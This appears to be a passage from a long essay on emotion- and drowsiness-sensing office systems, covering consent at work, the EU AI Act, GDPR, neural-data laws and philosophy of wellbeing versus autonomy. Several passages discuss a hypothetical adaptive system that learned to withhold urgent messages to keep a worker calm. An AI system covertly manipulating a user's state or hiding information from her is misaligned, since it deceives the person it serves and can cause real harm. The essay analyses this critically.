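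A survey had supported the company. Of the passengers interviewed, 76.3% liked the music and 17.1% didn't care or didn't know. Another 3.6% disliked it but would accept the majority's wishes, and 3% were firmly opposed. But the interviewers spoke only to people on vehicles with radios, so they would have missed anyone who had started walking to work to avoid the noise. The percentages also didn't measure how strongly the 3% objected. Justice Felix Frankfurter objected so strongly that he took no part in the case, calling himself "a victim of the practice".

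Justice William Douglas dissented. He wrote that passengers had boarded voluntarily in one sense, but many had no other way to get to work, and pressure from circumstances can be "as real as compulsion which comes from a command". A person in a restaurant can get up and leave, whereas the streetcar audience was captive. Douglas worried mainly about propaganda. He accepted that the current purpose was benign, but thought that if people could be forced to listen to music, they could be forced to listen to political messages too.

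The U.S. Supreme Court quoted his line about the captive audience in *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974), a case brought by a candidate for state office who had been refused advertising space on public transport. His argument also applies to the office, where an employee is captive for eight hours a day rather than for a streetcar ride, and the owner of the room also pays her wages. A camera installed to adjust the temperature could later be used to rank the staff by how awake they looked.

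### One room, two people

Suppose the woman at the desk shares a small office with a colleague who has slept badly. She likes fresh air but gets cold easily. The system can cool the room strongly, cool it slightly or leave it alone. The scores below are invented, and a positive number is an improvement.

| Action | Colleague | Woman | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cooling | +5 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
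| Slight cooling | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that maximizes the sum chooses strong cooling, which leaves her worse off. A system that protects whoever does worse chooses slight cooling. So does one that requires both people to agree to any change, because she would refuse strong cooling and they both gain from slight cooling.

The result of maximizing the sum depends on treating the two people's scores as comparable. If the colleague's readings simply swing more widely than hers, the designer might halve his scores to correct for this. Strong cooling would then total 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 and slight cooling 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the system would choose slight cooling, even though nothing about how either person feels would have changed. Eyelid and pulse measurements don't establish how much one person's alertness is worth relative to another's discomfort.

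Requiring agreement has a different weakness, which is that it favours whatever is already happening. If the room started out strongly cooled, the colleague could refuse to change it, since slight cooling would lower his wellbeing score by 4 points. The rule would then protect the outcome that harms her. He might win her consent to strong cooling by giving something up, such as lending her his heater, but he can't transfer wellbeing points to her as he could money.

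Now suppose she refuses to let the system measure her. It has only her colleague's scores of 5, 1 and 0, so it cools the room strongly. By protecting her privacy, she loses her influence over the temperature. To avoid this, the system should let people who decline sensing enter their preferences by hand, and give those preferences the same weight as anyone else's readings.

Larger rooms make all this harder. If any one person's drowsiness can trigger the cooling, false alarms multiply. With ten people, and a detector that wrongly flags each alert person in 20% of time windows, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given window is

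1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

if the errors are independent. Even at 1% per person it would be almost 10%. The designer could wait until half the room seemed sleepy, which would prevent most of these errors but would amount to majority rule. Unanimous agreement also becomes unlikely. If each of twenty people has a 95% chance of agreeing to a change, all twenty will agree only about 36% of the time. Ohio State University's *Adaptive Multi-User Biofeedback Ambience Control Platform* offers a system that would respond to the "collective needs" of groups, including in workplaces, but the description doesn't explain how it would settle a conflict between them.

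Ordinary offices don't require unanimity about the thermostat, and it would be odd to demand it just because software is adjusting the temperature. A reasonable compromise is to decide about sensing and temperature separately. Each person could veto the sensing of her own body, since that concerns her alone. The group could choose the temperature by some collective rule, within limits that protect those who feel the cold most.

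### Refusing an employer

A veto is useful only if people feel free to use it. Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues explored this in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), a study of 15 people from ten organizations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India. They asked participants to imagine that their workplace had introduced Amellio, a fictional app that collects data from a work device and a wearable sensor and tells employees about their wellbeing. In the scenario, using Amellio was optional, but managers encouraged it.

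That encouragement is the problem, because an employee who hopes for promotion can treat a manager's enthusiasm as an instruction, even when the manager sincerely believes that the app is optional. In the focus groups, Chowdhary and colleagues found that workers can give "meaningless" consent because the power imbalance makes it hard to say no. Employers should worry about this too, because someone who joined under pressure has little reason to wear the sensor properly, which makes the data less useful.

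The participants discussed several remedies, including a clearer consent screen with more detailed choices, a conversation in which employees could question their manager and one of the app's developers, and a government policy on how companies handle employees' health data. They wanted changes to both the technology and the policies around it.

This is useful evidence about why workers might feel unable to refuse, but it doesn't show how many feel that way. The researchers recruited partly through their contacts and deliberately included people with experience of privacy, law or AI, who may be warier than most. The participants were also judging an imaginary app. Polls about workplace music are more favourable but are no better evidence. Muzak told Time that more than 85% of its customers enjoyed its music, but the company was polling about its own product, and enjoying music doesn't show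 that someone would accept a camera.

Refusing to be monitored can also reveal health information. In an invented example, 20 of 100 employees have a health reason for being sleepy at work, such as a sleep disorder. Twelve of them decline the drowsiness camera, as do 8 of the other 80. A manager who knows that an employee declined could then estimate a 60% chance that the employee has a health problem, up from 20%. With other numbers, the manager would still learn something as long as employees with a health problem were more likely to refuse than the rest.

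Accepting is also informative, since only 8 of the 80 who said yes (10%) have a health reason. Alert employees therefore benefit from joining, and as more of them join, refusing looks more suspicious, even if nobody makes a threat.

Keeping refusals private would relieve the pressure to take part, but that is difficult in a room where colleagues can see tape over a camera. It might be better to give everyone the same equipment, switched off, and let people turn it on without telling anyone. Many sensors would then be off at any moment for various reasons, so a switched-off sensor wouldn't necessarily reveal a refusal. The vendor, rather than the employer, should hold the settings and report to the employer only on groups large enough to hide individuals.

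Workers could also negotiate together. During the Second World War, the question of whether music would help in American factories came up in connection with joint committees of workers and managers, and the War Production Board's *Music in War Plants* surveyed its use. A union can refuse a system, or demand limits on it, without revealing which members objected. It could still vote for something a few members hate, as most of Washington's passengers did. Collective agreement is therefore a good way to set the terms of a system but a poor substitute for each person's permission to be measured. The European Union's ban on inferring emotions at work is based partly on the same imbalance of power between employers and workers.

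### Personal devices and separate zones

If sharing air causes the problem, the obvious remedy is to give each person their own. iF Design's *Linea* (2019) describes a personal air conditioner from Daikin, planned for 2020, built into a partition that unfolds around the desk. It senses the user's physical condition and adjusts the temperature, humidity and scent inside the partition. The colleague could then have his strong cooling without chilling the woman. Daikin's idea of aiming cold air at individual sleepers would also spare everyone else, but the whole office would see who was being cooled.

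Personal control can help without any body sensing. Tanabe (田邉) tested simple measures, such as lighter clothing and individual controls, for Japanese offices that run warm in summer to save energy (*28℃オフィスにおける生産性・着衣・省エネルギー・室内環境に関する研究（１）生産性・経済性に関する研究*). People performed better and complained less of fatigue when they were more satisfied with the temperature. This doesn't prove that satisfaction caused the better work, but it suggests that employers who want productivity could start by giving people fans.

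Another option is to divide the space into zones and let people choose the one that suits them. TOTO's *空間データの協創プラットフォーム『CRESNECT』プロジェクトに新たに4社が参画* (2019), a press release, describes a shared office in Tokyo that worked this way, where Daikin and eight other companies tested their products. It had open seating with adjustable air, light and scent, booths for concentration that used sensors to adapt to each person, and booths for naps. Unlike the 2018 system, it let a sleepy person sleep. The first product to come out of the tests was a fan unit that imitates natural wind, according to JARN's *Daikin Commercializes Wind Units that Reproduce Natural Wind* (2021).

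The people in that office were paying members who could go elsewhere. A receptionist can't leave her desk for the warm zone, and an employee may avoid the nap booth if her manager can see its door. Meetings also put everyone in one room, whatever conditions they prefer. The Tokyo office planned to analyse the voices in its meeting rooms and spray a scent to suit the mood, and people could have avoided the scent only by leaving.

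Separating the air also doesn't restrict who sees the data. One of the Tokyo partners, the insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido, wanted to explore new health services by analysing measurements of stress and concentration. A personal air conditioner could give an employer a more detailed record than a shared one, because every adjustment would be linked to a named person.

Employers could find out fairly cheaply whether their staff really want the sensing. They could give everyone the same personal fan and heater, offer automatic control as a private option, and have the vendor report only how many people were still using automatic control after three months. If most had gone back to the manual controls, the employer would have little reason to keep the sensors.

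## What does the law allow?

Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, an employer probably can't install a lamp that responds to a worker's stress, but may be able to install an air conditioner that responds to a worker's drowsiness. The European Commission interprets the Act to mean that inferring stress counts as inferring an emotion, while drowsiness is a physical state. A hotel could install either system, though it would have to tell guests about the lamp.

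### The ban at work and in education

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

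The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data. This article therefore allows software that infers a worker's mood from the wording of her emails, but bans software that infers it from how she types. The Commission's list of biometric data also includes heartbeats, eye movements and the brain's electrical activity.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data count as biometric only if they can identify someone, but the Commission says the AI Act has no such requirement. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, objects that under one of the Act's recitals, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court agreed, an employer could argue that a wristband's pulse readings are too crude to identify anyone and so fall outside the ban.

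The Act's list of emotions includes anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, but not stress. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and the European Commission gives examples that closely resemble the woman's lamp. An employer may not use AI devices or digital assistants to measure employees' anxiety from their stress levels, or to measure their boredom. The Commission also rejects health as a justification for general stress monitoring, even when the system is meant to detect burnout or depression, and it limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices.

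The safety exception is also narrow. An employer could monitor stress or concentration if a lapse would pose a specific danger, for example to someone handling dangerous chemicals, but couldn't use the data to assess that person's work. The employer would also have to consider whether a less intrusive measure would be enough.

The Commission says that educational institutions may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. A lecture hall that brightened its lights whenever students' faces suggested boredom would therefore be unlawful. A university may still track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at notes, as long as the software doesn't also infer that they are anxious.

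The Commission gives two main reasons for the ban: emotion recognition is unreliable, and workers and students have less power than the institutions that would monitor them. The first reason fits the near-zero link between the Garmin score and students' reported stress. Better sensors would weaken that reason but not the second.

The woman's consent makes no difference to this ban. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* lists only two exceptions, for medical and safety reasons. Even if the manager offered her a trial week, monthly renewal and an off switch, he couldn't lawfully give her the lamp.

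Training may be an exception. The European Commission would allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results don't reach the people responsible for personnel decisions and don't affect the working relationship. An employer might argue that private biofeedback is also training, because it teaches people to manage their stress. The argument is weaker for a lamp that calms people without teaching them anything.

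The Act is also unclear about a lamp that the woman buys herself and puts on her desk. It doesn't regulate people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, but it isn't obvious whether calming down to finish a report counts as one. A regulator would have little reason to pursue her. The manufacturer would take a bigger risk if it advertised the lamp for offices.

### One office, two systems

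The ban applies only to AI systems. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A lamp that dims whenever the pulse rises by 20% might therefore fall outside the ban, but a lamp that uses a trained stress detector would not, even if it dimmed at the same moments. The GDPR would cover the pulse readings in both cases.

It is harder to say whether the ban covers a learning system whose reward is simply a lower heart rate and whose software labels nothing "stress". The vendor could say that it doesn't infer emotions. The Commission warns employers not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", and it would probably be just as sceptical of "arousal" if the vendor advertised the lamp as a remedy for stress. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban's application is unclear when inferring emotions isn't a system's main purpose,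 and a lamp that never reports a feeling to anyone would be a good test case.

An air conditioner like the one Daikin and NEC tested, which cooled an office when workers' eyelids drooped, seems to fall outside the ban even though it was meant to raise productivity. Under the Act's recitals, emotions don't include physical states such as pain or fatigue. Their example is a system that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents, but the wording doesn't limit the exclusion to safety.

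A system that detects sleepiness might not stay outside the rules on emotion recognition. It can easily misclassify boredom as sleepiness, and if its vendor added an "engagement" score based on the same video, the system would be inferring what the Commission counts as an emotion. The Forum points out that tiredness can produce expressions that look like emotions, so regulators may have trouble telling the two kinds of system apart.

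The law restricts the lamp more than the air conditioner, which is hard to justify by how much each system intrudes on people. The lamp reads one person's pulse and changes the light on her desk, while the air conditioner films people's faces and cools everyone in the room. The woman can't get the lamp from her employer even if she wants it, and the AI Act doesn't let her veto the cold air. An employer who used the video to rank staff by alertness would face stricter rules, because the Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk.

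### Hidden influence is banned only if it is harmful

Article 5 also bans some kinds of manipulation, wherever they occur. Four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These aim to distort a person's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
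4. That behaviour causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A lamp that changes too slowly to notice might meet the second condition. The European Commission says subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, including through sights, sounds or touches too subtle to notice. It also lists mood-altering background audio as a manipulative technique, but its example is audio that makes people so anxious and distressed that they behave in ways that do significant harm. Calming rain sounds also alter mood, but they rarely lead someone to make a harmful decision.

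The manipulation ban also requires the harm to come from the person's behaviour. If the woman's lamp reduced her sleep, as one schedule did in the American lighting study, the harm would come directly from the light rather than from a distorted decision. The ban would not cover that harm, however serious it became, and she would have to rely on other law, such as workplace health and safety rules. The ban was evidently written for systems that steer choices, and it is poorly suited to systems that act on the body.

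The ban would be a better fit for the system that learned to withhold urgent messages. Keeping relevant information from the woman impairs her decisions, and if the message came from her doctor, the harm could be significant. The manager wouldn't need to have intended this. The Commission says that the ban covers manipulative techniques a system learns by itself, including through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A provider has a better defence if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions, which gives it a legal reason to prevent a lamp's software from accessing the messages.

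In judging whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe and lasting the effects are, how many people they reach and how vulnerable those people are. Brief, reversible effects may count if they happen often. A manager who dims the lights once before asking an employee to work the weekend is unlikely to have broken this rule. He would be more likely to break it if he did this every week until she was exhausted.

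In the Commission's view, hidden influence that helps people can fall outside the manipulation ban. One of its examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel some discomfort, but the Commission considers significant harm unlikely. It reaches the same conclusion about a music service that infers listeners' emotions and picks songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. By this reasoning, the ban would not cover a lamp that secretly calms people.

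This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's stated reason for the ban, which is to protect people's autonomy as well as their wellbeing. Elsewhere, the Commission says that a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques without being manipulative if the app discloses them and users freely agree, and it expects explicit consent for medical treatment. But it doesn't mention consent in the smoking example, so a designer could read the guidelines as allowing secrecy whenever the effects are good enough.

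The secret lamp could still be illegal under other laws. In an office, the ban on inferring emotions would apply. If a hotel used the lamp's soft light to sell massages, it could fall under EU consumer law, which covers misleading and aggressive sales practices whether or not they cause significant harm.

### Outside work and school

Emotion recognition is generally legal elsewhere in the EU, but the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep technical records and let people oversee the system. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes emotion recognition.

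Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hotel that installs stress-sensing lamps in November 2027 could therefore keep them for years without meeting the new requirements. The bans in Article 5 have no such exception.

Consumer wearables will probably fall into the same category. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, these systems include AI in smartwatches that detects feelings from data such as heart rate. A watch that reports only the pulse wouldn't fit that description, so manufacturers have a reason to hesitate before adding a stress score.

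Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally has had to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires this information to be clear and given no later than the first exposure. Some systems used in criminal investigations are exempt.

This is much less than a person would need for informed consent. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that the notice doesn't have to give the system's purpose. A card saying that the room uses emotion recognition might be enough, even if it didn't mention the lamp or what state the hotel wanted its guests to be in. The GDPR partly fills this gap by requiring organisations to tell people why they are collecting personal data. Neither law requires an indicator light that comes on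 whenever the lamp is responding.

| System | Ban on inferring emotions | AI Act duty to inform | High-risk rules from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's stress-sensing lamp | Applies | Informing her doesn't lift the ban | Complying doesn't lift the ban |
| Employer's drowsiness-sensing air conditioner | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | Only if it also evaluates workers |
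| Hotel's stress-sensing lamp | Doesn't apply to guests | Applies | Apply |
| The woman's own lamp at home | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Apply to the manufacturer |

The table assumes that each lamp counts as an AI system. In the last case, the exclusion for personal use also affects people other than the user. In Picard's example, the host of a party asked a computer for a peaceful ambience. The host would have no duty under the AI Act to tell the guests that the computer was reading their emotions.

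### Consent to the use of health data

The GDPR applies whether or not a system uses AI. It generally forbids organisations from processing data about a person's health, but explicit consent is one exception. The consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

A pulse reading isn't always health data in the legal sense, but it is hard to classify as anything else once a company stores months of readings that could reveal an illness, or turns them into a stress score. Budapest Bank used software to analyse emotions in recorded phone calls. In a 2022 case, the Hungarian data protection authority treated this information as ordinary personal data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but still found that the bank had broken the law and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority also stressed that employees are vulnerable because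 of their subordinate position.

Consent is a weak legal basis at work because employers have power over their employees. The GDPR's recitals say that consent shouldn't count where there is a clear imbalance of power. In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the EU's data protection authorities applied this idea to wearables and considered it highly unlikely that employees could validly consent to an employer monitoring their health data. They thought the processing would still be unlawful if an outside company collected the data and gave the employer only aggregate figures.

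A workplace scheme in which the vendor keeps the readings and reports only totals protects individuals from their manager fairly well. It would still face a serious problem, because the authorities objected that employees aren't free to refuse. They were less concerned about an employer who gives staff a fitness tracker as a present and can't see any of the data. Their opinion is not binding and was issued before the GDPR began to apply, but employers have no less power over their staff now than they did then.

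The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes the drowsiness camera, but the employer would still need a legal basis under the GDPR for filming people's eyes all day, and would have to show that the filming was necessary and proportionate. That would be difficult if opening a window or providing desk fans worked nearly as well.

These rules may change. The EU is negotiating a separate package on data and cybersecurity, and the law firm Freshfields reports that agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

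### Enforcement so far

Breaking the AI Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Failing to inform people about emotion recognition can cost up to €15 million or 3%. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to the national authority, so the woman wouldn't need her employer's cooperation.

Regulators have been able to penalize violations of the bans since 2 August 2025. About six months later, another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. It also described responsibility for enforcement as scattered among many national bodies. No case about a stress-sensing workplace seems to have become public since. This may be because companies are complying, or because regulators don't know what companies have in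 their offices.

For now, the Budapest Bank decision is a better guide to what a regulator might do than anything under the AI Act. The case concerned voices rather than pulses, but the authority objected to the same practice, an employer inferring what its staff feel.

### Laws about brain data

Several places outside the EU have based their rules on the bodily signal itself rather than on what is inferred from it. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the change, then bought an Insight headset, which records the brain's electrical activity, from the American company Emotiv. The company stored his recordings in its cloud. He sued, arguing that this exposed him to risks such as hacking and uses he hadn't agreed to.

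In *Girardi v. Emotiv* (2023), Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. The company had argued that he accepted its terms of service and that the data it kept for research was anonymised. The court held that research required separate, express consent, and that accepting the general terms did not provide it. It also told the health and customs authorities to check whether Emotiv's device complied with the law.

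The ruling gives some support to the view that consent signed at the start shouldn't cover every later use of a person's data. But it concerned a device that read brain activity, and the court didn't have to decide when a company may alter a person's mental state. A wristband might also fall outside the constitutional protection of brain activity, although the same provision protects mental integrity more generally.

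In the United States, no federal law resembles the EU's workplace ban, but at least four states have added neural data to their privacy laws. The definitions differ in ways that matter for the lamp:

| State | What counts as neural data | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Only if used to identify someone, and not for employees |
| California (2024) | The same measurements, unless inferred from non-neural information | Covers employees, but gives a right to limit some uses instead of requiring consent first |
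| Montana (2025) | Similar measurements, excluding downstream effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate | Part of a law on genetic privacy |
| Connecticut (2025) | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Not for employees |

The heart and the sweat glands both respond to nerves, so a lawyer could argue that a wristband measures the peripheral nervous system indirectly. That argument would be difficult to make in California, which excludes inferences, and in Montana, which excludes downstream effects. Connecticut's definition rules it out. The woman would have more protection under these laws if her lamp responded to a brain-sensing headband, even if the wristband revealed just as much about her stress. Other privacy laws might still protect her pulse as health data.

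The EU's workplace ban avoids this problem because it depends on whether a system infers an emotion, so it applies to headbands and wristbands alike. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which states count as emotions. Drowsiness does not, so the drowsiness camera falls outside the ban.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. UNESCO warns against using the technology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, and calls for explicit consent and full transparency. It also asks for better regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. The recommendation doesn't bind governments, and it mainly covers technology that records or acts on the nervous system. To apply its advice to offices like the woman's, a government would have to write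 a law that also covered cameras, wristbands and thermostats.

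## How should measured wellbeing be weighed against autonomy?

Suppose the system in the woman's office lowers her stress score from 60 to 54. The law may determine whether her employer can install the system, but not whether she is better off or whether a benefit to her would justify changing her state for her. The answers to those two questions depend partly on what wellbeing is, since that determines how much the six-point drop matters.

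### What a pulse can measure under each theory

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a person's life is going for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three main kinds of theory. Hedonists think wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, while desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think that things such as knowledge and friendship also make a life go better, not just because they please people or satisfy their desires.

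A wristband's pulse readings might not distinguish pleasure from pain. This is a problem even under hedonism, the theory of wellbeing that seems to suit a wristband best, because pleasure and pain are at least states of the wearer. Jeremy Bentham held that the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is, with pleasure counted as positive and pain as negative. A wristband can record how long a pulse stays high and how far it rises, but twenty minutes of delight might produce the same readings as twenty minutes of panic. If the wearer has equal amounts of both, a system that dampens them equally lowers her measured arousal but leaves her balance of pleasure over pain unchanged.

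Philosophers also disagree about what happiness is. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* lists four accounts: tranquility, a high balance of pleasure over pain, satisfaction with one's life, and a stable emotional condition. A slow pulse is fairly good evidence of tranquility but almost no evidence of satisfaction with one's life. An engineer who makes calm the target state has therefore taken a side in this dispute, perhaps without realizing it.

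A sensor is a worse measure of wellbeing on desire theories, because a pulse doesn't show what anyone wants. If the woman wants to write a good report, her desire is satisfied only if the report is good. A theory that simply adds up satisfied desires also implies that some addictions make your life better. Derek Parfit's example is an imaginary drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which a free dose always satisfies. On this theory, a room that made the woman dependent on rain sounds and then played them every day would also improve her life. Desire theorists can avoid this by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as a desire not to need the rain, but someone would have to ask the woman whether she has that desire.

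On an objective list theory, the readings might help to measure health if they predict illness, but they wouldn't measure friendship or knowledge. A system that optimized for them could do harm, for example by discouraging someone from telling a friend an unwelcome truth, which raises the pulse but may save the friendship.

So a stress score is at best a rough estimate of one part of wellbeing. The Garmin score tracked students' own ratings so weakly that a six-point fall could easily have nothing to do with how the woman feels. The harder moral question arises if she does feel calmer, so we will assume from here on that she does.

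### Feeling better in a false world

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You could choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you wouldn't know they were artificial. He thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them.

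Most people seem to agree with him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites two studies in which 84% and 71% of participants were against plugging in. But a popular judgment can still be wrong, and hedonists can explain why this one is popular. People who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so believing that novels and friendships matter for their own sake may make people happier. If so, we would have this intuition even if hedonism were true.

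The woman's lamp is very different from Nozick's machine, because she still has a real report to write and real colleagues. The system that withheld urgent messages is more like the machine, because it made her feel that nothing needed her attention when something did, and her calm depended on not knowing. A hedonist can object to that system only because of the trouble it causes later, but someone who shares Nozick's view can object even if it causes none.

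### When stress is the fitting response

Becoming physically calmer can also be a loss when a person has good reason to be upset. Suppose the woman's manager promised to share out an absent colleague's work but has given it to her for the third month running. When she thinks about this at her desk, her pulse rises and the lamp grows warmer to calm her.

Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, separates the question of whether anger does any good from the question of whether it fits the facts. On her account, anger is apt only if there has been a real moral violation, the angry person knows about it and is angry because of it, and the anger is in proportion to it. None of these conditions concerns the anger's results. If a man cheats on his partner and tells her not to be angry because it will only make him cheat more, he may be right about the effect, but he has given her another reason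 to be angry.

Srinivasan argues that apt anger is valuable even when it makes things worse for the angry person. It is a way of appreciating an injustice rather than merely knowing about it, much as being moved by a painting is a way of appreciating its beauty. The angry person also calls on others to recognise the wrong. Srinivasan thinks someone who knew about every injustice and always acted well, but felt nothing, would be missing something. In an older version of this dispute, the Stoics wanted to subordinate emotion completely to intellect, and Augustine, whom Cowie quotes, replied that people stirred by no emotion "lose every shred of humanity".

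Critics of anger, such as Martha Nussbaum, object that it clouds judgment and drives away allies. Srinivasan grants for the sake of argument that anger usually backfires and accepts that giving it up may sometimes be worthwhile, but she argues that giving it up is still a sacrifice. Victims of injustice may have to choose between responding to it aptly and protecting themselves, and she calls being forced into this choice "affective injustice".

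In one of her examples, a victim of racism has a condition that would make his blood pressure rise dangerously if he got angry, so he must choose between justified anger and staying alive. A device that lowered his blood pressure without affecting his anger would free him from that choice, whereas one that calmed him down would make it for him. Designers can't tell from sensors that track arousal which kind of device they have built.

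This argument covers only some office stress, because much of it has nothing to do with injustice, and Srinivasan's requirement that anger be proportionate rules out rage over a small slight. Fear of a deadline can also be fitting, but panic is not when the woman has four hours to write two pages. Calming her in these cases may involve no such loss.

The lamp might also hide the problem from the people who could fix it. If thirty employees' stress scores rise after a new rota, that is evidence against the rota, even if the scores are a poor guide to how any one employee feels. A system that calms all thirty removes this evidence without changing the rota.

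### Trading autonomy against benefit

Even if being calmer is good for the woman, changing her state without her agreement may still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because the person acting believes it will do her good. An act can be paternalistic even if she never objects, since she may not know about it. If the manager also wants more work out of her, his act isn't purely paternalistic, and he can't use her good to justify the part that serves the company.

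If he cares only about her, he might say that a large enough benefit outweighs a small loss of autonomy. Arneson makes the best case for allowing such trades in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. He argues that every right protects an interest, and that some violations damage that interest far more than others. Your right to your property covers a spare shirt button, but losing the button hardly matters. Similarly, a seat belt law interferes with people's choices far less than a theocracy that dictates how they live. Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to ban interference absolutely, even when the loss of autonomy is slight and the stakes for the person's own good are enormous.

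His argument does little to support the manager, because the lamp's benefit is also slight, and the manager could have achieved most of it without secrecy. Suppose a secret lamp helps her by 10 units, a lamp she has agreed to helps by 8, and the secrecy reduces her autonomy by 5 units. The secret lamp's net benefit is then 10 − 5 = 5, which is less than 8. These numbers are invented, but they show why the manager has to weigh the lost autonomy against the 2 units that secrecy adds rather than all 10.

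A practical objection to trading autonomy for measured wellbeing is that autonomy is easy to overlook. A dashboard shows the stress score to a decimal place, but nobody has a number for autonomy. The person weighing the two may also gain from the result.

### Treating autonomy as a limit

Others think that benefit can't override autonomy at all. On many views inspired by Immanuel Kant, denying an adult the right to make her own decisions treats her as a means to her own good. Arneson describes a strict version, hard antipaternalism, on which nobody may override a competent adult's free choice that harms no one else, even if the choice is careless or mistaken. He compares the person to a sovereign country, which has the right to base its economic policy on delusions without military interference from its neighbours.

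This position has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how good the sensor is. A manager with a perfect stress detector would know more about the woman's state but would have no more authority over it.

The weakness of treating autonomy as a strict limit is that it forbids some interference that nearly everyone would welcome. If someone is about to sprinkle poison on their food because they think it's salt, it seems absurd to respect their choice. It is also hard to say which influences cross the limit. Colleagues cheer each other up without asking, and few people would say this violates anyone's autonomy. A defender could reply that the limit applies to measuring a person's state and deliberately altering it, which would cover a lamp that does this but not the colleagues.

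### Counting autonomy as part of wellbeing

Autonomy can also count as part of wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on wellbeing notes that an objective list could include living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. John Stuart Mill thought a person's way of arranging his life is best because it is "his own mode", whether or not it is best in itself. On this view, a stress score is an incomplete measure of wellbeing because it leaves out autonomy.

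Self-determination theory, a related theory in psychology with a great deal of data behind it, holds that people need autonomy, meaning acting willingly, as well as competence and connection with others. *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, totaling 12,906 people, and found a correlation of 0.46 between autonomy and how well people felt their lives were going, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation in wellbeing. The link did not differ significantly between the two regions, which counts against the idea that only Westerners value autonomy.

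*Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes* (Hagger and Star, 2026) analysed 192 studies. In its model, employees whose leaders supported their needs one standard deviation more had wellbeing about 0.54 standard deviations higher and burnout about 0.16 standard deviations lower.

This evidence is less informative about autonomy than it seems. All 192 studies were correlational, and 157 surveyed people only once, so happier employees may simply describe their managers more kindly. A sense of competence, another need in the model, was also more strongly linked than autonomy to finding work worthwhile (0.52 against 0.17), and chance could explain the link for autonomy.

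More importantly for the lamp case, studies of self-determination theory measure whether people feel autonomous. An employee who doesn't know that a lamp is changing her state has no reason to feel less free, so a survey would find no loss of autonomy. The experience machine raises the same problem, because it gives people the feeling of writing a novel or making a friend when they have done neither. Self-determination theory gives the manager a reason not to pressure the employee into using the lamp, but its questionnaires can't show what is wrong with hiding it from her. To explain why hiding it is wrong, he would need the philosophical claim that actually governing one's own life is good for a person.

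People who know about a device can feel a loss of autonomy. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* cites a review by Schönau and colleagues that found many examples of users who worried about feeling alienated or not in control. *Conceptualising an Initial Design Space for Guidance in Digital Physical Activity Support* (2026) warns that overly controlling exercise guidance could weaken people's own motivation or make them dependent on it.

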